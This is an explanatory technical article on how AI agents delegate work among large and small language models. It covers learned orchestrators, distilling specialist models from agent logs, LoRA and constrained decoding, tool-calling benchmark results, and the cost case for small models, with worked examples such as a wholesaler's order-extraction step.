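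In one experiment, GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, could each call the same four models and were told to get the best results at the lowest cost. On 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of PhD-level knowledge in many subjects, Qwen3-8B delegated to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, while GPT-5 chose either GPT-5 or the cheaper GPT-5-mini in 98%. In the main experiments, which had a larger set of tools, GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini about twice as often as it called GPT-5.

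Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose which model handles each step. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, makes one tool call per turn, for up to 50 turns. Its tools include web search, a code interpreter, language models specialised in code or mathematics, and general language models up to GPT-5. All of them appear in the same format, so calling GPT-5 is much like calling a search engine.

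The orchestrator still reads descriptions of the models, but these are based on observed performance. Su and colleagues ran each model on ten training tasks and had another language model write the description from the attempts and their outcomes. The description of Qwen3-32B lists strengths in mathematics and biology, weaknesses in the exact naming of chemicals, and occasional mistakes in function arguments. This information is more useful for choosing a model than the download counts that HuggingGPT uses.

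#### The reward

Su and colleagues trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process adjusts its parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For each attempt, the software records whether it solved the task, its cost, its duration and how often it called each tool. It rescales each of these measures to between 0 and 1 across all attempts at the same task, with cheaper and faster attempts scoring higher. The reward is the sum of these values, weighted by how much the user cares about each, but a failed attempt always receives zero.

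An invented example shows why the zero matters. Correctness has a weight of 1, cost and time have weights of 0.5 each, and the choice of tools has a weight of 0.

| Attempt | Solved? | Cost | Time | Weighted sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 10 cents | 5 minutes | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| B | yes | 30 cents | 15 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | no | 2 cents | 1 minute | 1.00 | 0 |

The rule ensures that the orchestrator gains nothing from a quick, low-cost failure. Without it, attempt C would score as well as B simply by giving up quickly. Training compares each attempt's score with the group average, here 0.90, so it strongly favours A, slightly favours B and discourages C. If every attempt solves the task, the comparison depends only on cost, time and the user's preferences.

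The weights let users ask for different behaviour. One training example describes an employee who has confidential files on a company server and wants to avoid outside services. The matching weights favour local search and two open models the company can host itself, and are zero for web search and OpenAI's models. This part of the reward rises with the number of calls to a preferred tool, so among successful attempts it could favour one that makes unnecessary calls, unless the weight on cost is high enough to prevent this.

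Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices between training examples to keep the orchestrator from learning fixed patterns, such as always calling one particular model.

#### Results

ToolOrchestra's main comparison covers Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), τ²-Bench and FRAMES, whose questions each require information from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Cost and time are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES.

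| Model in control | Can call other models? | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | no | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

All five had search, a code interpreter and similar basic tools. Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1% on HLE and GPT-5 scored 35.1%. Su and colleagues calculate that Orchestrator-8B was 2.5 times as efficient as GPT-5.

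The two rows for Qwen3-8B help separate the effect of access to stronger models from the effect of training. With access alone, the HLE score rose from 4.7% to 30.6%, mostly because the model passed the work to GPT-5, and the cost rose almost to that of GPT-5 alone. Training added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. Training therefore helped mainly by teaching the model when it could do without GPT-5. On τ²-Bench, Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 in only about 40% of steps.

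A strong model can evidently do a task well and still be bad at choosing which other model should do it. GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models than when it worked alone, which Su and colleagues attribute to its tendency to default to GPT-5-mini.

The lead over GPT-5 is less secure than the saving. On HLE it is only two points. On τ²-Bench, Su and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-5's published score of 84.2%, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's 80.2%. OpenAI has also released newer models since GPT-5 came out in 2025, including GPT-5.6. A newer model working alone might well beat these scores, but an orchestrator could call that model too, so the 2025 comparison doesn't show which arrangement is better now.

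Su and colleagues tested how far the skill transfers by replacing the models Orchestrator-8B could call with ones absent from its training, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. Orchestrator-8B still did better than every other model they put in control of the new set, including GPT-5, but its HLE score fell to 22.0% and its average cost rose to 34.8 cents. It seems to have learned something general about delegation, though its results still depend on which models are available.

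### E³-Orch and COLLATOR: which choice deserves the credit?

Orchestrator-8B receives one reward for a whole attempt, which may contain dozens of calls. If the attempt fails, the reward doesn't show whether the orchestrator chose the wrong model at turn 3 or sent a bad question at turn 12. Two systems from 2026 are designed to assign credit to smaller decisions.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, train a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator that plans one milestone at a time. It proposes an intermediate goal, breaks it into a dependency graph of subtasks, assigns each subtask to an executor and reads the combined results before proposing the next goal. This is a compromise between HuggingGPT's fixed plan and an agent that decides one step at a time. Between 16.7% and 40.4% of the orchestrator's calls to executors ran in parallel.

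To judge a decision during training, the software keeps everything that happened before it, replaces only that decision and runs the rest of the task again. Comparing several of these branches from the same point shows whether one plan leads to more successes or lower costs than another. If *k* of *n* branches succeed after a decision, its performance reward is the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in *n* tries. One success in one try gives about 0.83, while four in four gives more than 0.99, because a single success is more likely to be luck.

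A separate cost reward compares each decision with its alternatives from the same starting point. Unlike in ToolOrchestra, a low-cost decision can earn this reward even when the task fails, so the system relies on the performance reward to outweigh it. When Liu and colleagues removed the cost reward, accuracy dropped slightly, but token use rose by 24% to 82%.

E³-Orch had two executor models, a weaker, cheaper one and a stronger, more expensive one. It learned to choose between them according to the type of work, rather than simply use the cheaper one. During training, the cheaper model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks.

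It also had the highest score on all seven benchmarks, beating the next best method by 0.7 to 3.8 points. With GPT-5-mini as the executor, it scored 26.2% on HLE, compared with 16.8% for GPT-5-mini working as an ordinary ReAct agent. These results support this way of training an orchestrator over the other methods tested, but the comparison didn't include ToolOrchestra or a leading model of 2026 working alone.

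In *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator designs the whole team before any work starts. It writes a structured specification that gives each agent a role, a particular duty, a capacity level and a list of the other agents whose results it needs. The capacity level determines which model does the work. Code checks the specification and then runs it.

These choices belong in one document because they affect each other. An agent that only verifies a sum can use a weaker model than one that solves it, but only if it receives the solution. During training, the software changes one field at a time. For example, it might lower an agent's capacity by one level, replace its duty with a generic one or remove a dependency. It runs the original and changed versions and applies the difference in reward only to the words in that field. If the weaker model does as well, the orchestrator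 learns that the stronger one was unnecessary there.

When Chen and colleagues stopped choosing a capacity level for each agent, token usage on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, roughly doubled from 2,056 to 4,154, weighted by model capacity. Accuracy fell from 86.22% to 84.65%. COLLATOR averaged 90.72% over six benchmarks, compared with 86.76% for a single agent that answers several times and takes the most common answer. However, these benchmarks are old and fairly easy. On one of them, MultiArith from 2015, the single agent scored 98.83%, which left almost no room for improvement.

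COLLATOR's specification also has the weakness of any fixed plan. If an agent with a cheap model fails, the orchestrator can't give the subtask to a better model halfway through. E³-Orch can do so at the next milestone and Orchestrator-8B at the next turn, but both must call the orchestrator more often. COLLATOR's approach seems best for short tasks with predictable parts, and Orchestrator-8B's for tasks where a surprising result may change which model is needed.

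### Model choice in current products

Commercial products already use routing. Li and colleagues name GPT-5 and HuggingChat Omni, Hugging Face's chat service, as systems that route requests in real time. OpenRouter offers a router that selects from a pool of models. The company sets the pool, and users could not change it when Li and colleagues tested the router.

Liu and colleagues list Claude Code's agent teams, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm as products that use orchestration for longer tasks. A team or swarm can be one model in many roles, so you can't tell from these names alone whether a cheaper model handles the subtasks.

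Liu and colleagues think most orchestration still depends on hand-written rules and prompts. Rules at least make the choice of model predictable. Qwen3-8B sent most of its work to GPT-5 even though it was told to keep costs low, so a developer who relies on a prompt should record which models the orchestrator calls and what they cost.

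## How is a small model turned into a specialist?

Routers and orchestrators can only choose among the models they have, and a small general-purpose model may do a narrow job badly until someone trains it to do better. An agent that runs on a large model produces training examples as it works, because every call leaves a prompt and a reply. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes six steps for using these records to move calls from the large model to small specialists.

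### From logs to a specialist

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that handles email. In one recurring step, a large model reads a customer's message and copies the product code, quantity, delivery date and address into a fixed JSON format for the ordering software. The wholesaler wants a small model to take over this step.

The first step is to log every model call except those used to converse directly with a user. Each record contains the prompt, the reply and any tool call. Belcak and colleagues recommend encrypting the logs, restricting access to them and removing anything that identifies where the data came from.

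As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model. The next step is to clean the data. The wholesaler has to remove personal details, because the specialist could otherwise reveal one customer's data to another. The specialist still has to learn to copy addresses, so the wholesaler can replace each one with an invented address in both the email and the JSON. It should also drop any order that staff later corrected.

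Software then clusters the logged calls by similarity to find recurring tasks, such as extracting orders or summarising complaints. Clustering may be unnecessary if the agent's code uses a separate prompt for each task, because the prompt already identifies the task.

For each task, the wholesaler picks one or more candidate models based on how well they follow instructions, how they score on similar tasks, how much memory they need and what their licences allow. It then fine-tunes them on the examples for that task.

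Belcak and colleagues mention distillation as an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning, but the two overlap here because the large model wrote the logged answers, so a small model that trains on them already imitates it. A fuller kind of distillation uses the large model's probabilities for every possible next token. Training minimises the average of D(*p*_T ‖ *p*_S) over the answer's tokens, where *p*_T and *p*_S are the probabilities from the large and small models and D measures how far apart they are. This gives the small model more information per example, but the developer needs access to those probabilities.

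The last step is to repeat the process with new data, retraining the specialist and the router as the work changes.

### Is the specialist good enough?

The six steps don't include an acceptance test, so the wholesaler has to add one. Before training, it sets aside 1,000 emails more recent than the training examples, and staff write the correct answers by hand. If the wholesaler used the large model's answers instead, the specialist would be scored as correct when it copied the large model's mistakes.

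Suppose the large model gets all four fields right in 97% of these emails, and the wholesaler will accept a specialist that scores at least 96%. With 1,000 emails, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two models. A more sensitive method is to compare them email by email and count the emails that only one of them got right.

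*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison on Wactorz, a home-automation agent with five types of model call, using small models without fine-tuning. The best all-round local model was Gemma4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion parameters per token.

| Type of call | Gemma4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
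| Sort the user's request | 33 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Classify a home-management request | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Control devices | 110 of 116 | 115 of 116 |
| Plan an automation | 44 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Write the code for it | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Only the difference in writing code was statistically significant. Extracting orders may therefore not need a specialist, so the wholesaler should test an untuned model first. The other differences could still be real, though. On device control, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 was right in all five cases where the models' scores differed.

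The test set also needs emails that contain no order. In Wactorz, Gemma4 E2B took some action on 87.2% of requests for devices the building didn't have, while Qwen3.5 4B did nothing on 56 of 77 requests it should have carried out. These are opposite faults, but the two models' overall scores for device control were fairly close, at 56.0% and 50.9%.

Once the specialist passes, it becomes the first model in a cascade, with the large model as the fallback. Software checks that the product code is in the catalogue, the quantity is positive and the date is in the future. Staff can also review a small random sample of the accepted orders, because a wrong quantity may pass every check. The errors they find become training examples for the next round.

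### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Fine-tuning every parameter takes far more memory than running the model. For each parameter it adjusts, the training software typically also stores two running averages and a gradient, which indicates how to change the parameter.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of parameters, W. LoRA adds two thin matrices, A and B, so the layer computes

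W*x* + BA*x*

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so together they contain 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B. The rank limits how complicated the change to W can be, on the assumption that a narrow task needs only a fairly simple one.

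After training, the developer can add BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as the original. The developer can also keep A and B separate, so that one base model can serve several tasks.

QLoRA saves more memory by also storing the frozen parameters at lower precision, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, a model with 7 billion parameters shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. In *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025) combined LoRA with 4-bit parameters to fine-tune Zephyr-7B on a single graphics processor that Google Colab provides free.

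### Making invalid output impossible

Fine-tuning makes the right format more likely but doesn't guarantee it. NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI* claims that a small model trained on one format won't produce malformed output because it hasn't learned any others. This seems too strong, because fine-tuning doesn't erase everything a model learned earlier, and a model can make mistakes within a single format. Lira and colleagues trained their model to write commands for Cisco network equipment, and only 57% of its answers had fully correct syntax.

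Constrained decoding guarantees valid syntax, as long as the model finishes its answer. The developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. Before the model produces each token, software works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws the next token from them. After `"quantity":`, for example, the wholesaler's grammar might allow only digits.

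A grammar can also restrict the product code to codes in the catalogue, but the model can still choose the wrong one. Kasnesis and colleagues looked at 70 commands that models had issued in response to impossible requests. Of these, 53 named a real device in the building, so a list of valid devices would not have blocked them. The grammar must allow an empty answer, because otherwise the model has to invent an order when an email contains none, such as a complaint.

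### Training an agent's roles separately

Extracting an order takes one model call, but an agent also has to decide what to do next and explain the result. *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different team from HuggingGPT's) describes α-UMi, a system that divides this work among three small models.

On each turn, the planner reads the request and the history, writes a short rationale and decides whether to use a tool, answer the user or give up. If it decides to use a tool, the caller reads the rationale and writes the tool call. Code runs the call and adds the result to the history, and the planner takes another turn. When the planner has enough information, the summariser writes the reply.

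The researchers first train a single LLaMA-2 model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on the whole job with ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use public web services. They then make three copies of the trained model and continue training each on the same requests, but count only the errors in that copy's own part. The caller, for instance, receives the rationales as input but learns only from its mistakes in tool calls.

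The main comparison measured how often each arrangement matched a reference solution at each step, using tools that had appeared in training. The table gives F1 for arguments, a measure TaskBench also uses.

| Arrangement | Right next step (%) | Right tool (%) | Invented tool names (%) | Arguments (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 81.9 | 53.3 | 2.3 | 45.6 |
| One 7B model in three roles | 85.1 | 51.8 | 3.0 | 44.3 |
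| Three 7B models, second stage only | 87.5 | 45.1 | 7.7 | 38.0 |
| α-UMi, three 7B models | 88.9 | 58.9 | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| One 13B model | 81.0 | 59.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 |

Splitting the roles from the start improved planning but made tool calls worse, probably because a caller that never learned the whole task understood the requests less well. Giving one model three roles didn't improve tool calls either. α-UMi improved both planning and tool calls by combining a shared first stage of training with separate parameters for each role. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the single model had almost stopped improving by its third pass through the data.

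α-UMi stores three models, or 21 billion parameters, so the 13-billion-parameter model is also a relevant comparison. α-UMi planned better and invented fewer tools, but was very slightly worse at choosing tools and writing arguments. It took about as long per task as the single 7-billion-parameter model because only one of its three models works at a time.

The reference solutions came from ChatGPT, so these scores partly measure agreement with ChatGPT. In a separate test on live web services, where ChatGPT judged success, the smaller α-UMi completed 70.9% of tasks and GPT-4 completed 71.1%. The paper gives 60.7% for ToolLLaMA, a single 7-billion-parameter model also trained on ToolBench, but ToolLLaMA's six scores average 66.7%, so α-UMi's lead is about 4 points rather than 10.

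Two other early systems divided the work differently. Lumos (2023) trained one module to write subgoals in ordinary language and another to turn them into tool calls. TinyAgent (2024), an assistant for Mac computers, had one small model write the whole plan of tool calls and used a separate classifier to choose which tool descriptions to include in the prompt. All three systems used models that are now outdated. Newer small models are already better at tool calls, so they may gain less from separate training.

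### Copying a large agent's behaviour

A developer can also train one small model to imitate complete runs of a large agent. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B work on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems. The large model worked like a ReAct agent but wrote its searches and calculations as code. The researchers discarded runs with wrong answers and trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the rest, using LoRA with a rank of 64. The small models learned to produce the thoughts and the code, but not the results that the tools return.

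The table shows average scores over eight sets of questions. The large model scored 46.0% as an agent.

| Size of small model | Prompted to act as an agent | Trained on reasoning only | Trained on agent runs | With two additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.8 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 7.9 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 21.2 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 36.5 | 33.5 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

Training on agent runs improved the 0.5-billion-parameter model by more than 17 points over prompting, but the 7-billion-parameter model by only about 3. The smaller models needed training even to write code that ran.

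One of the two additions changes how the large model produces its examples. With the other, the agent generates eight candidate actions at each step, discards those that cause errors and chooses one with the most common result. This takes more computation and works only for actions that are harmless to try, such as a search or a calculation, and not for actions such as sending an email.

The small model doesn't always need a larger teacher. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with tools simulated by Qwen3-8B. The small models can practise without access to the real services, though they may also learn from the simulator's mistakes.

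### How good are small models at tool calls?

The most common test is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Its "simple" questions need one call to the only tool available. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains that "multiple" questions offer several tools but need only one call, while "parallel" questions need several calls that don't depend on each other. A fourth category combines "multiple" and "parallel".

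In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) used a separate small model to make tool calls and described the tools in its ordinary instructions. The usual "native" method puts the descriptions in a special format that the model learned in training. These are the percentage scores on BFCL's standard questions.

| Model | Tool descriptions | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Both |
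|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | ordinary instructions | 96.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B | native | 75.3 | 96.5 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | native | 72.6 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | native | 72.9 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 77.5 |

A model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 4.5 Sonnet in three of the four categories. Its large lead on simple questions came almost entirely from the way it received the tool descriptions. The researchers tested the large models only in native mode, so those models might improve by a similar amount with ordinary instructions. Both large models also have newer successors. The method didn't help every small model. On BFCL's "live" questions, which come from users, Phi-4 Mini scored 44.3% with it and 62.5% with a more conventional prompt.

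Size alone is a poor guide to how well a model calls functions. On an older version of BFCL, *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports 55.1% for Mify-Coder, which has 2.5 billion parameters, and 12.0% for OLMo-3-7B. Llama-3.3-70B scored 77.3%.

Quantisation also affects some models much more than others. At about 4 bits per parameter, Qwen-3 4B with reasoning turned on dropped from 94.1% to 93.5% on the standard questions, but Gemma-3 4B dropped from 81.9% to 60.4%. A developer should test the compressed model that will run.

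These questions are easier than most of an agent's work because no call depends on the result of another. According to *TinyLLM* (2025), BFCL also tests whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none fits and whether it can handle a longer exchange, but the scores in the table don't cover either ability.

### An applied case: configuring a network

Lira and colleagues trained their network specialist without agent logs. They divided Cisco's manuals into passages of up to 1,000 characters and used Llama-3-8B to extract pairs of requirements and commands. A script removed incomplete pairs, leaving 5,104. The researchers then had the requirements rewritten as questions, which gave better results in training. The final 5,097 pairs are about half the minimum in Belcak and colleagues' rule of thumb.

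In a test on 99 requirements, the specialist did better than its developers' earlier system, which used a local language model without fine-tuning. The specialist's syntax was fully correct in 57% of cases, compared with 42% for the earlier system, and its commands met the requirement in 74%, compared with 64%. It took less than 5 minutes for most requests, while the earlier system took from 5 to 20.

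With only 99 requirements, the 10-point gain in meeting the requirement could be due to chance. At least 17% of the answers counted as meeting the requirement even though their syntax wasn't fully correct, and a network device might reject them. At most 57% were usable without repair. A grammar for Cisco commands could fix much of the syntax, but not the answers that configure the wrong thing.

### How specialists fail

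The wholesaler's specialist may do well on ordinary orders. If it then receives "same as last time, but double it" and its training data contained nothing similar, it will probably fill in all four fields anyway. New inputs don't always cause trouble, though. α-UMi chose the right tool in 60.5% of steps with tools it had never seen in training, about the same as with familiar ones, but the type of task and the format of the descriptions hadn't changed. Lira and colleagues' specialist learned from the manuals for one version of Cisco's software, so another manufacturer's equipment would be a much bigger change.

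Narrow training can also damage other abilities. In *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), a model improved at tool calls after fine-tuning but could then do little else. This matters less if a router sends it only requests that need tool calls, but it is a problem when the model should ask the user a question instead. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

Tools also change after training. If the ordering software renames "quantity" to "units", the specialist may keep using the old name, and the software will reject the order. A change in meaning is worse, because if the same field starts to count boxes instead of single items, every order will still look valid. In one of α-UMi's test cases, a video-search service had stopped working, and the planner used the error message to direct the caller to another service. That works only if the failure produces an error. In Wactorz, one function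 returned an empty list every time, so correctly written programs kept running and reported zero.

Errors in the training examples carry over to the specialist. Qwen2.5-32B solved 79.2% of one set of mathematics problems by step-by-step reasoning but only 69.2% as an agent. The 3-billion-parameter model also did worse as an agent, scoring 61.8% after training on reasoning and 54.0% after training on agent runs. Kang and colleagues tried to correct this by starting each of Qwen2.5-32B's agent runs with the first step of its ordinary reasoning. This helped on the hardest problems, but the small models then searched less and relied more on facts memorised in training, which raises the risk of invented facts.

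Discarding runs with wrong answers removes only some of the bad examples, because a run can reach the right answer by poor reasoning. Extracted data can be wrong too. In one printed example from the network dataset, the request is for a routing protocol on all interfaces, but the command covers only those in a single address range.

The wholesaler's fallback does not protect against errors the specialist learned from the large model. If the large model reads 3/4 as 4 March when customers mean 3 April, the specialist will learn to do the same, and any email it passes back will go to a model that makes the same mistake.

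## Why use many small models instead of one large one?

Small specialised models take effort to train, test and retrain as the work changes, so a developer needs a good reason to use them. The best-known argument for them comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, in which Belcak and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA argue that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, suit that work better than large models, and necessarily cost less for the vast majority of it.

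Belcak and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion than their paper's title suggests. They want agents to use small models by default and a large one for general reasoning and open conversation. Arize's write-up of a talk, *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, summarises the advice as keeping a strong general model for deciding and planning. Belcak describes the paper there as a position piece that collects observations and evidence.

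NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument. Its blog post about the paper promotes its Nemotron models and NeMo software as tools for this approach, although its project page states that the views are the authors' own. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run large models, so it could profit either way. Still, independent measurements should count for more than the paper's own estimates.

### Are small models capable enough?

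An agent uses very little of what a large model can do. The wholesaler's order-extraction step, for example, only copies four fields from an email, so it doesn't need a model that knows about law or poetry. Belcak and colleagues add that small models are catching up. Microsoft's Phi-3 small, with 7 billion parameters, matched models of the same generation with up to 70 billion on language understanding and commonsense reasoning. The SmolLM2 models, which have at most 1.7 billion, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. These are benchmark scores, however, and don't show that a small model can take over an agent's calls.

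The main objection is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. Supporters of this view cite scaling laws, the observed patterns in how language models improve as they grow. They also cite a hypothesis that large models have a "semantic hub", which connects meanings across languages and kinds of data.

Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling studies keep architecture constant, whereas small models can benefit from different architectures. A developer can also fine-tune a small model for the task or let it reason for longer. They argue that the deeper understanding attributed to a semantic hub adds little, because agents break complex work into very simple subtasks.

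Developers mostly need to know whether the small model is good enough, not which model is better. The answer depends on how well someone has simplified the work, and longer reasoning reduces some of the small model's price advantage.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, tested this on seven business tasks, such as auditing attendance records and approving budgets. They put small models into a general-purpose harness, which is the code, instructions and tools around a model. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to analyse each small model's failures and rewrite the harness for that model and task.

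| Model | Accuracy in general harness | Accuracy in adapted harness | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | not tested | $1.74 |
| Gemma4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% | $0.10 |

The cost figures for the small models apply when they run in the adapted harness. For budget approval, this harness gave Gemma4 26B a fixed plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message twice. Its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's 97.3%.

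Small models can be capable enough, but usually only after someone has narrowed the job. The method worked best on repetitive tasks. When the researchers mixed more kinds of workflow into two of the tasks, average accuracy in the adapted harness dropped from 89.1% to 68.0%. The only model tested with fewer than 10 billion parameters stayed at 25.0%, while the two that did well are mixture-of-experts models with 26 and 30 billion total parameters. Gemini might also have become cheaper or more accurate in an adapted harness.

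Fine-tuning can also close the gap between small and large models. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, writes that small models fail most narrow production tasks without fine-tuning. His example is an agent that decides whether it is safe to assign a caregiver to a shift. He trained Qwen3-8B on 11,600 recorded decisions by GPT-5.4-nano. The trained model reached 91.3% agreement with GPT-5.4-nano, and its median response time was about 2.5 times shorter.

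When Wang ran GPT-5.4-nano again, its answers matched only 72.7% of its own recorded decisions. Wang takes this as a sign that the small model may be more consistent. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if GPT-5.4-nano's yes-or-no answers varied at random in the same way both times, no imitator could match more than about 84% of the recorded decisions on average. The two tests probably used different conditions, and neither measures how many of the decisions were right.

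### Do small models suit agents better?

Belcak and colleagues prefer a small model trained on a single output format to a general model that can produce many, but the advantage comes from the training, not the size. In *Less Is More* (2026), a test of chatbots for analysing software, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters failed to fill in a JSON form correctly in 35% to 47% of attempts, while models with 70 and 72 billion parameters produced a valid form every time.

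Small models are also quick to retrain. Fine-tuning one takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so a developer can add or correct a behaviour overnight. But a developer using a general model can often change its behaviour in minutes by editing the prompt. Wang's method is to develop the behaviour with prompts on a larger model, and train the small one only once the behaviour has settled.

Small models can also run on the user's own hardware, so private data can stay there. In a letter on NVIDIA's page of correspondence about the paper, a reader, Alexei Novikov, points out that many financial institutions can't send personal data or bank secrets to an outside model. This is a strong reason to run a model locally, but a bank with enough servers can also run a large open model. And if the agent's planner is an outside service, the bank still has to control what the specialised models send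 to the planner.

That letter, from July 2025, is the only one on the page, which also mentions a backlog. It is friendly, so one has to look to later experiments for serious criticism of the position.

### Serving costs and idle hardware

Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They cite other publications for this instead of measuring it. The range roughly matches the difference in size, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters. The gap in computation is smaller if the large model is a mixture of experts.

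One objection to using many small models is that a shared service running a large model can spread its costs over many customers. A processor costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per request as a large one when both are fully busy. If the large model's hardware is busy 60% of the time and the small model's only 6%, a request costs the same on either. A company that runs its own models also has to pay people to set them up and maintain them.

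Belcak and colleagues accept this objection as valid and say the "jury is still out". They expect better scheduling software to keep hardware busier, and one of their examples is Dynamo, another NVIDIA product. They also point to falling set-up costs.

Renting a small model can solve the problem of idle hardware, as long as other customers want the same model. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) lists the price of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, at the hosting company Chutes as $0.039 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol costs $2 and $10, which is about 51 times as much for input but only 8 times as much for output. A specialist trained for one wholesaler has only that wholesaler's traffic to keep its hardware busy, although several specialists can share a base model if they differ only in their LoRA parameters.

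Belcak and colleagues also acknowledge a distinct possibility that large models will keep their position simply because the industry has already built its data centres and tools around them. But they think the advantages of small models could plausibly overcome this.

### How much could an agent save?

Belcak and colleagues estimate how many of the calls to large models in three open-source agents could be handled reliably by specialised small models. The agents are MetaGPT, the simulated software company; Open Operator, which automates workflows; and Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs using screenshots and simulated mouse and keyboard input.

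The paper describes the kinds of calls each agent makes, judges which ones look routine and estimates the percentage that a small model could handle. The estimates don't come from counting calls or running a small model in the agent, so they are informed guesses. The highest estimate, for Cradle, is also the least certain, because Cradle needs models that can interpret images and the paper mostly leaves out such models.

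If every call costs the same, replacing a share *s* of them with a model that is *g* times cheaper saves

*s* × (1 − 1/*g*)

of the total.

| Agent | Calls replaced | Saving if 10 times cheaper | Saving if 30 times cheaper | Saving if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 60% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Open Operator | 40% | 36% | 39% | 40% |
| Cradle | 70% | 63% | 68% | 70% |

The percentage saved cannot exceed the share of calls moved to a small model, because the other calls still cost the full price. Cutting the small model's price by a further two-thirds saves MetaGPT only another 4 percentage points, so finding more calls that a small model can handle matters more.

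Calls rarely cost the same, however, so *s* has to be the share of spending that goes to the calls handed over. If the 60% of calls that MetaGPT could hand over were short and made up only 20% of its bill, using models that cost a tenth as much for them would cut the bill by 18%.

Kasnesis and colleagues studied a home-automation agent called Wactorz. When Claude Sonnet 5 handled every call in their benchmark, device control made up 41% of the calls but 81% of the spending, because each device-control prompt listed every device in the building. A medium-sized local model was good at this step. Moving device control and the two classification steps to local models cut the bill by 82%, while accuracy dropped from 95.4% to 93.9%.

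A developer might also reduce that cost without changing models, because providers charge less for input that repeats from one call to the next. In Gu and Lin's price list, repeated input costs a twentieth as much as new input.

### Agents whose calls were replaced

Kasnesis and colleagues also tested Wactorz in a real building, where a person judged whether each request had the right effect. The table excludes three requests affected by faults unrelated to the choice of model.

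| Calls sent to the hosted model | Requests completed | Hosted spending |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 of 43 | $2.47 |
| Only planning and writing code | 39 of 43 | $0.70 |
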